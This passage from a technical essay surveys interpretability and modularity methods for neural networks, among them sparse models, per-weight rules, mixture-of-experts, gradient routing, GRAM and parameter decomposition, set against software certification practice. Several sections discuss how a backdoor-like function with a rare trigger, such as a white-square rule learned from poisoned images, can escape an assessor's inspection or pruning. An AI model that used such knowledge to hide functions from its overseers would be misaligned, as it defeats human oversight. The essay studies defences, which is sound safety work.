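A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights do not form such blocks. Gao and colleagues cite about 989 trillion operations a second for solid blocks on Nvidia's H100 chip, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else.

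With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same makes circuits smaller and predictions better. But Gao and colleagues could not keep their models easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and a year later the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) described this as still difficult. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

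The extra computation matters less for small networks, so developers might accept 1,000 times as much for a collision avoidance network with 300 neurons. But all the experiments here used language models, so it is not known whether sparse training would give such a network readable circuits.

To get the benefits of sparsity without giving up dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with converters called bridges that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

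Without such a link, a sparse model may reveal little about a dense one. Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important groups of connections in a dense model and in its 75% sparse counterpart. On proofs that both models solved, the share of groups common to both lists was 0.163, compared with about 0.155 expected by chance. For attention heads, the overlap was 0.03 when ties in the scores were broken at random. The initial figure was 0.67 because many heads had tied scores and the program broke the ties in a fixed order.

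Yan and colleagues started from a dense model, the older language model GPT-2 Small, and replaced each table of weights with the product of two sparse tables. They then briefly trained the non-zero numbers. The resulting model predicted text as well as their sparse model trained from scratch (an error of 3.44 against 3.45), and the brief training used less than 1% as much text.

However, the sparse tables only approximate the original model. The standard version of the method fits them to ordinary text, so a function with a rare trigger could be missing from the copy but remain in the original. An assessor who approved the copy would have missed it. Developers could avoid this by deploying the copy instead of the original, if it performs well enough.

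### Testing one weight at a time

Searching for a circuit starts with a task that someone has thought of, so it would not lead to the exception at 777 feet. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) start with the weights instead. For each non-zero weight in a sample from the feed-forward layers, they ask when it matters:

1. They run the model on a body of text twice, once as it is and once with the weight set to zero, and measure how much the predictions change at each token.
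2. They collect the places that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. They give these passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which writes 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short Python function that is true or false at every token.
4. They score the rules, keep the best one, and test it on text that the language model has not seen.

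To score a rule, they measure the model's average prediction error in four conditions. *E* is the error of the intact model, and *E*(off) is the error with the weight at zero everywhere. *E*(rule) is the error when the weight is present only where the rule is true, and *E*(not rule) is the error when it is present only where the rule is false. Their definitions are equivalent to:

recovery = (*E*(off) − *E*(rule)) / (*E*(off) − *E*)

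inverse = (*E*(off) − *E*(not rule)) / (*E*(off) − *E*)

**score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)**

Suppose the error is 2.0000 for the intact model and 2.0010 without the weight. If the error is 2.0001 with the weight present only where the rule is true, the recovery is 0.9. If the error is 2.0008 with the weight present only where the rule is false, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8.

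A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of the tokens. Without the second condition, a rule that is always true would pass with a perfect score. A rule that is true for a random half of the tokens would score about 0.5 and fail.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested four models. One is a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, with about 99% of its weights at zero. Two come from Drori and were trained on SimpleStories; one has about 98% of its weights at zero, and the other is its dense counterpart. The fourth, Pythia-70m, is a small dense model trained on a wide range of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say Drori's two models have the same architecture, which would make them the fairest comparison. But elsewhere they describe the pair as a sparse core with a dense output stage, which Drori does not mention.

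The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights whose rule passed. The robust rate counts a rule only if its average score on ten further pieces of text was high enough and clearly not due to chance.

| Model | Text used to write the rule (%) | New text (%) | Robust rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
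| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The relative gap between sparse and dense models grew as the test became stricter. Most of the rules that seemed to work in the dense models fit only a particular piece of text. When three other language models wrote the rules, the order of the four models stayed the same, but the rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points. The 15% therefore depends on who or what writes the rules as well as on the network.

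In every model, removing one weight changed the error by anywhere from less than 0.000001 to more than 0.001, a range of four orders of magnitude. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with an effect of at least 0.0001 had a robust rule. The dense models had very few weights with effects that large.

Some rules are very simple. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters only at the words "import" and "from". Its rule has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. A neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, with separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among others. Someone who looked only at when the neuron was active would have labelled it "detects digits" and missed these distinctions.

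*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) gives weaker evidence that parts of OpenAI's sparse model specialise. For example, Wilam compared code that uses Python's `break` statement with code that has the word "break" only in a comment, string or name. For a group of six simple statements, 10 of the 16 most consistently active outputs in one layer responded to the statement and not just to the word. For built-in functions such as `print`, none of 36 did. Wilam did not remove any of these outputs to test their effect, so they may not affect the model's predictions. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) found that limiting how many neurons are active, instead of how many weights are non-zero, can also make neurons easier to describe.

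### A rule is not a requirement

A rule for a weight and a trace from a line of code to a requirement both attach a short description to a small part of a program, but only the trace gives the reason the part exists. Line 4 of the landing-gear program, for example, exists because the program is required to give a warning below 500 feet with the gear up. The rule for the "import" weight describes when the weight matters. It does not describe what the weight does to the prediction, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge, and it does not show whether anyone wanted that effect.

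A weight can have a clear rule and still only make predictions worse. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, analyses a one-layer transformer by calculating the direct effect of each token on each possible next token. After the token "IN", the strongest of these effects favours "utions", as if the two formed a word. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this effect changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. The effect is a by-product of passing 4,096 tokens through 256 channels. A rule for it would be simple ("the token is IN") but would not reveal the mistake.

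The same work therefore measures separately how much a connection changes the output and whether removing it makes predictions better or worse. This is closer to what an assessor needs, but it tests the connection against the training data, not against a requirement. No user would want the white-square rule in Usman and colleagues' digit reader, but the weights behind it would count as helpful because the rule improved predictions on 600 altered training images.

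Rules could still help an assessor. If the rule for a weight were "the image has a white square in the corner" or "the height is 777 feet", the assessor would ask why, and would have a specific input to test and a specific weight to remove. The method can produce such a rule only if the trigger occurs in the text or images used to measure the weight's effect.

### The weights without a rule

Even in the best of the four models, 85% of the sampled non-zero weights have no robust rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most of the model's weights do have an explanation if one counts the zero weights, which contribute nothing. With 99% of weights at zero, the explained share would be above 99%. That figure would be of little use to an assessor, because a zero weight is like code that was never written.

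An assessor who applied DO-178C's approach would want an explanation for each remaining weight. Some weights may only need a better rule to explain them. For example, one weight in the quotation circuit matters inside an open string. The best rule for it scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, but 0.83 when they could also look back up to eight tokens. The rules still cannot express meaning, such as whether a word refers to a person, or track something over a long passage. A better language model or a richer set of rules would probably explain more weights.

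Other weights may have several functions that no single short rule covers. Developers could retrain the network with more channels, to reduce the need for one weight to serve several functions, and repeat the analysis.

The weights with almost no measured effect are the hardest to interpret. Some may do nothing, like the constant on line 1 of the landing-gear program, while others may belong to a function that the text never triggered. An assessor cannot distinguish the two from these measurements, just as a neuron that stays inactive on a sample is not necessarily dead. For a small ReLU network, a solver could search for an input on which the weight matters, but for a language model the assessor could only measure the weight's effect on more text, including unusual text.

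Deleting every weight without a rule would resemble removing extraneous code, but it would probably ruin the model, because about three-quarters of the weights with large effects have no robust rule. Deleting only the weakest would do less damage. In the one-layer transformer, the least effective 70% of direct effects could be removed while raising prediction error by only 0.01. However, these direct effects are not the stored weights, and writing them out separately expands the model from 2.9 million numbers to about 331 million. Like other pruning, deleting by average effect on ordinary text can also remove a rare function that a requirement calls for.

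## Modules that can be removed or switched off

Deactivated code, such as the line that passes the landing-gear warning to a voice unit, stays in a program on purpose because other aircraft need it. A network could have a counterpart if developers confined a function to a module, a part that they can remove or switch off as a whole. They would then have to justify each module instead of each weight. To do the job of deactivated code, a module has to pass three tests:

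- It holds the whole of the function, so that the function disappears with it.
- Little else depends on it, so that everything the requirements call for still works without it.
- It cannot switch on by accident.

The voice line passes all three tests as long as nothing can change the constant `VOICE_FITTED`. Knight Capital's Power Peg failed the last test because a flag on an incoming order could still trigger it.

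### Experts and the router

Many large language models already have parts that run only some of the time. In a mixture-of-experts model, a feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router gives every expert a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share(*i*) = *e*^score(*i*) / (*e*^score(1) + *e*^score(2) + …)

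The layer then runs only the *k* experts with the largest shares, multiplies each one's output by its share, and adds the results. Some models also have shared experts that run on every token.

Suppose a layer has four experts and *k* is 2. To keep the numbers simple, each expert outputs a single number:

| Expert | Score | Share | Output if it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | −1 |
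| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.03 | 100 |

Experts 1 and 2 run, and the layer outputs 0.64 × 3 − 0.24 × 1, or about 1.7. Expert 4 would have dominated the result, but the computer never calculates its output. An unselected expert is therefore closer to skipped code than an inactive neuron is. If expert 4 never runs during testing, it resembles a block of unexecuted code, and a coverage tool could list it.

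Such gaps should be rare, because developers usually train against them. A common penalty, called the load-balancing loss, is:

number of experts × (*f*(1) × *P*(1) + *f*(2) × *P*(2) + …)

Here *f*(*i*) is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*(*i*) is its average share. With four experts and one expert per token, the penalty is 4 if one expert takes everything and 1 if all four are used equally. Training therefore pushes tokens towards idle experts even if no requirement needs them.

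An expert that stays idle throughout the tests could still be used later, because the router computes its scores from trained weights and might select that expert for a rare token. Developers can prevent this by removing the expert from the router's list in ordinary code, which they can test like any other code. Doing so does not establish whether the expert contains a function worth removing.

### What the experts specialise in

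Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, grouped tokens by the experts that processed them in a standard mixture-of-experts model. The groups corresponded to prepositions, proper names or definite articles, and the tokens of a single document were scattered across many groups. Experts in subjects such as medicine and law, as the name suggests, would be more useful.

They also tried keeping only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as physics or history, in a model with 128 experts per layer. Keeping a quarter of them lowered accuracy on questions about that subject by about 10 percentage points, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 15. The full model answered only about 42% of one of these sets of questions correctly, and guessing would get about 25%, so a 15-point loss would remove most of its advantage over guessing.

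Within the experts, however, the neurons that contribute most do differ by subject. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored individual neurons in six models by the size of their contribution, taking into account how much weight the router gave their expert. They picked the top 6.25% of neurons for each of nine groups of texts, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different groups.

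Those neurons do not have experts to themselves. Only 28% to 40% of a group's top neurons were absent from every other group's list, though some groups differed only in format, such as multiple-choice questions instead of free answers. Most of these exclusive neurons were in 13% to 23% of the experts, but those experts also served other subjects. When Zhou and colleagues pruned one of the models, pruning individual neurons across all experts preserved more of its abilities than removing whole experts. An ordinary expert therefore fails the first two tests, because it holds only some of a subject's neurons and other subjects use it too.

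### Experts grouped by subject

Developers can build separate modules into a network during training. Wang and colleagues describe two earlier systems, FlexOlmo and BTX, whose developers divided the training text into fixed subjects, trained separate experts on them and merged the experts. This method requires someone to choose the subjects in advance and label the text.

EMO, the model that Wang and colleagues trained, needs no labels because it relies on each document usually staying on one subject. The router averages its shares over all tokens in a document, selects the experts with the highest averages as a pool, and routes each token only to experts in that pool. The pool size varies at random between documents so that the model does not depend on one size. Wang and colleagues calculated the load-balancing penalty over many documents at once. Over only a few, it would work against the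 shared pool by spreading each document's tokens across more experts.

The resulting groups of experts correspond to subjects such as health, US politics, and reviews of films and music. Keeping only a quarter of EMO's experts lowered scores on the matching subject by about 1 percentage point, and keeping only an eighth lowered them by about 3. The full model did almost as well as a standard one trained on the same text. It was slightly better on one of five sets of tests and up to 2 points worse on the others.

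These experiments show that a small group of experts is enough to handle a subject, but they do not show that the other experts have no ability in it. A model that kept only the mathematics experts could be good at mathematics, while the full model could still do some mathematics without them. Wang and colleagues suggest, as a future use, switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in products for children.

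### Choosing where a function is learned

Gradient routing starts with a choice of which function to remove. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control which weights each training example changes. They multiply some of the derivatives used in training by a factor that depends on the example. A factor of 1 leaves a derivative unchanged, and a factor of 0 blocks it.

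Suppose a network's output is *a* + *b*, both weights start at 0, and an unwanted function requires an output of 1. Ordinary training raises both weights to 0.5, so deleting *b* leaves half the function. If developers block the derivative for *a* on these examples, *a* stays at 0 and *b* rises to 1, so deleting *b* removes the whole function.

Cloud and colleagues tried to remove virology from a language model with 0.7 billion weights. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and directed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary web text to repair it, and finally on two virology texts to see whether the ability would return. The table gives the prediction error:

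| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

The deletion harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text even more than on virology text, so the model relied on these neurons for much more than virology. The repair fixed nearly all of the damage on ordinary text, but the two rounds of training also reversed about nine-tenths of the damage on virology. A small but real difference between the two kinds of text remained. It was almost as large when the researchers excluded the 20 chosen tokens from the measurement, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

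Cloud and colleagues call this wider effect absorption. Once the reserved part responds to a subject, it also helps with related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. In another model, they directed only the token "California" to one channel, and tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that channel too. Absorption is useful when labels are incomplete, but it could also draw in related knowledge that the model is required to have.

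### Removing biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method in work with Anthropic. Their version, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of training text differently:

- On text labelled as the unwanted subject, only the reserved weights change.
- On text labelled as wanted, the reserved weights are held at zero, so the rest of the model has to manage without them.
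- On text without a clear label, training proceeds normally.

Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Deleting these raised the error on biology more than leaving all the biology articles out of the training data did. Leaving out those articles doesn't remove the biology that appears in articles on other subjects, such as medicine. The method slightly worsened performance on general topics, by as much as losing 5% or 6% of the training computation would (the paper gives both figures).

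To test whether biology was really gone, the researchers retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost it:

| How biology was removed | Retraining steps | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, which alters a finished model | 50 | 13 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 |
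| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 |

RMU disrupts a finished model's internal representation of a subject, and the quick recovery suggests that most of the knowledge remained. The model trained with selective gradient masking had to learn biology almost from scratch. Its slightly weaker general ability may explain part of the delay, because in the later stages it recovered at about the same rate as an equally weak model trained without biology articles.

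A separate experiment measured how much of a subject leaks outside the reserved weights. A small model was trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. The leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

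Removing or switching off a module does much better on the first two tests than deleting neurons from an ordinary network. The third test is easy to pass if developers delete the module's weights, because nothing is left to switch on. Retraining can still restore the function, and Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could also restore it by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt.

### A switch for each subject

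Deleting weights resembles removing code. Deactivated code stays in place, and the closest counterpart is GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Each feed-forward layer has a large core that always runs and a small module for each special subject:

output = core(*x*) + *m*(1) × module 1(*x*) + *m*(2) × module 2(*x*) + …

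Each *m* is a switch that developers set to 0 or 1, so GRAM has no trained router that could turn a module on, as a mixture-of-experts model does. The switch does the same job as `VOICE_FITTED`. Developers can write a requirement for it, test it, and show that no input can change it, using the same methods they use for other code.

Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and on four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. On virology text, the core and the virology module both ran. The module's weights changed on every batch of this text, while the shared core weights changed on only about half of the batches. On general text, a randomly chosen module was active about a fifth of the time, so that the core would work with or without an active module.

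Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that switching off a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as training a separate model without that text. The core performed nearly as well as an ordinary model. Retraining on about half a million tokens restored no more of the knowledge than it did in the separately trained models. Four switches give 16 combinations from a single training run. Turning on several modules at once did not make any of them worse, whereas small add-ons trained for each subject after the main training interfered with one another.

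Removing a module does not remove all of the model's ability on that module's subject, though. Roland and colleagues express performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, switching off the module for stories about deadlines left the model at 0.61 on those stories, while a model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because stories about deadlines use mostly the same English as other stories. The module holds what is specific to its subject and depends on the core for everything else.

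The results held in models with up to 5 billion weights, and larger models lost more of their knowledge of a subject when its module was off. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

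A smaller network with a narrow task might be an easier case. For the runway sign reader, gradient routing could extend the trace from training images to weights by using the images for each requirement to update a known module. This would work only if different requirements can rely on largely separate weights, and reading a sign in snow probably needs most of the same weights as reading it in fair weather.

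### Looking for modules in a finished network

All these methods require a new training run, but others find modules in a network that is already trained. In 2020 Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan split classifiers of handwritten characters and clothing into one module per class. They could swap modules between networks without retraining, and the recombined networks were about as accurate as the originals. An engineer could drop the class "7" by leaving out its module. But each module corresponds to a class, so a rule that labels any digit with a white square as a "7" would not get its own module.

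A more flexible method is to learn a mask over the network's weights. Researchers freeze the weights, attach a switch to each one, and train the switches to keep as few weights as possible while the network still does a chosen task. Róbert Csordás and colleagues used such masks in 2021 to test whether ordinary networks are modular, and found that networks often fail to reuse a part even where the same operation could be used in two places. A function may therefore exist in more than one copy, and deleting the copy that a mask identifies might leave another.

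A mask keeps or drops a whole weight. Parameter decomposition can also divide a weight between functions. If a weight is 0.7, one component might contribute 0.5 and another 0.2, and removing the first component lowers the weight to 0.2 instead of deleting it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for components that meet three conditions:

- Added together, they equal the network's original weights.
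- On any one input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the output.
- Each is as simple as possible, which they measure roughly by how many independent directions it uses across the layers.

They tested the method on small networks whose functions they already knew. In a network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition, the method found one component for each feature, even though the features shared neurons. It also recovered functions spread over several layers. An engineer could remove one of these functions by subtracting its component, without deleting neurons that other functions need.

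The method was slow and sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical for slightly larger networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a further version, VPD, which is the first in this series to decompose a full language model, though a small one with 67 million weights.

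### Components that can be turned down in any combination

VPD estimates how important each component is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A component with an importance of 0 should be removable for that token, completely or in part, without changing the output, while one with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength. The components are trained to be important for as few tokens as possible while keeping the output close to the original.

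The unimportant components must be removable in every combination, which is difficult to ensure. Suppose one component adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a simple test that removes them together would classify both as unnecessary, but removing only one shifts the output by 5. VPD therefore tests random combinations and also searches for those that change the output most.

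Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 components in their decomposition of the model, of which about 10,000 were ever important. The rest were unused slots in the decomposition, not dead parts of the model. On average, 205 components were important for a given token. Some had narrow roles, such as one that responds to the word "it". Others were important almost everywhere. For example, one pair helps the model attend to recent tokens and matters on more than 96% of all tokens, so removing it would affect nearly everything the model does.

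The components do not yet separate cleanly enough for an assessor to rely on them. This table shows how well the model predicts text when the unimportant components are reduced in different ways:

| Version of the model | Prediction error | Share of original training that gives the same error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100 |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82 |
| Unimportant components reduced at random | 2.84 | 27 |
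| Every component reduced to its importance | 2.99 | 9 |

A model that keeps only the components VPD identifies as important performs about as well as the original did after 9% of its training. Performance is worse with combinations of components chosen to do harm. The output was still partly sensible after a 20-step search for such a combination, but not after a 160-step search. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to these combinations is not necessarily desirable. It would matter for a certification argument, though, because a supposedly irrelevant part should not be able to ruin the result. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing components by hand, which at least shows that the components can guide a deliberate change.

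Components also have no built-in switch. An engineer can subtract a component from the stored weights so that it cannot turn back on by itself, but this changes weights that other components share.

### Functions that nobody named

Most of these methods remove a function that someone has specified in advance. Gradient routing needs examples of the function before training starts, and finding a weight mask requires choosing a task first.

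In the example of the digit reader with the white square, developers who knew about the 600 altered images could direct them to a module and then delete that module, but discarding the images would be simpler. If the developers did not know about the images, the white-square rule would end up in the core with everything else, and it would still work with every module switched off.

Gradient routing could still help with a function that developers have only partly discovered. If they had found 300 of the altered images and filtered them out, the network would still learn the rule from the other 300. With gradient routing, absorption might move what the network learns from those images into the module too. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, labels covered only half of the training data, and GRAM left the model at 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to lose, compared with 0.85 for filtering.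 Cloud and colleagues also suggest watching for inputs that strongly activate a module, which could help developers find examples they had missed.

EMO's groups of experts form without labels, so they can reveal a subject that nobody planned for. A developer who found a group for gambling could ask which requirement it served. Wang and colleagues add that a mathematics question might deserve a closer look if it activates the experts for creative writing. Both checks work at the level of subjects, so they could miss differences within one. For example, a network of this kind could send an image of a digit with a white square in the corner to the same experts as other images of digits.

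Parameter decomposition is the closest method to searching for code without a requirement, because it lists a network's parts before anyone has specified a function to look for. For the small language model, an assessor would review about 10,000 components instead of 28 million weights (excluding the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back). Each component is listed with the tokens on which it matters, so one that matters only for a white square or a height of 777 feet would stand out.

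As with the rules for single weights, this works only if the trigger occurs in the data. If it doesn't, the function could be split among several components, or lie in the small difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. VPD always treats this difference as unimportant.
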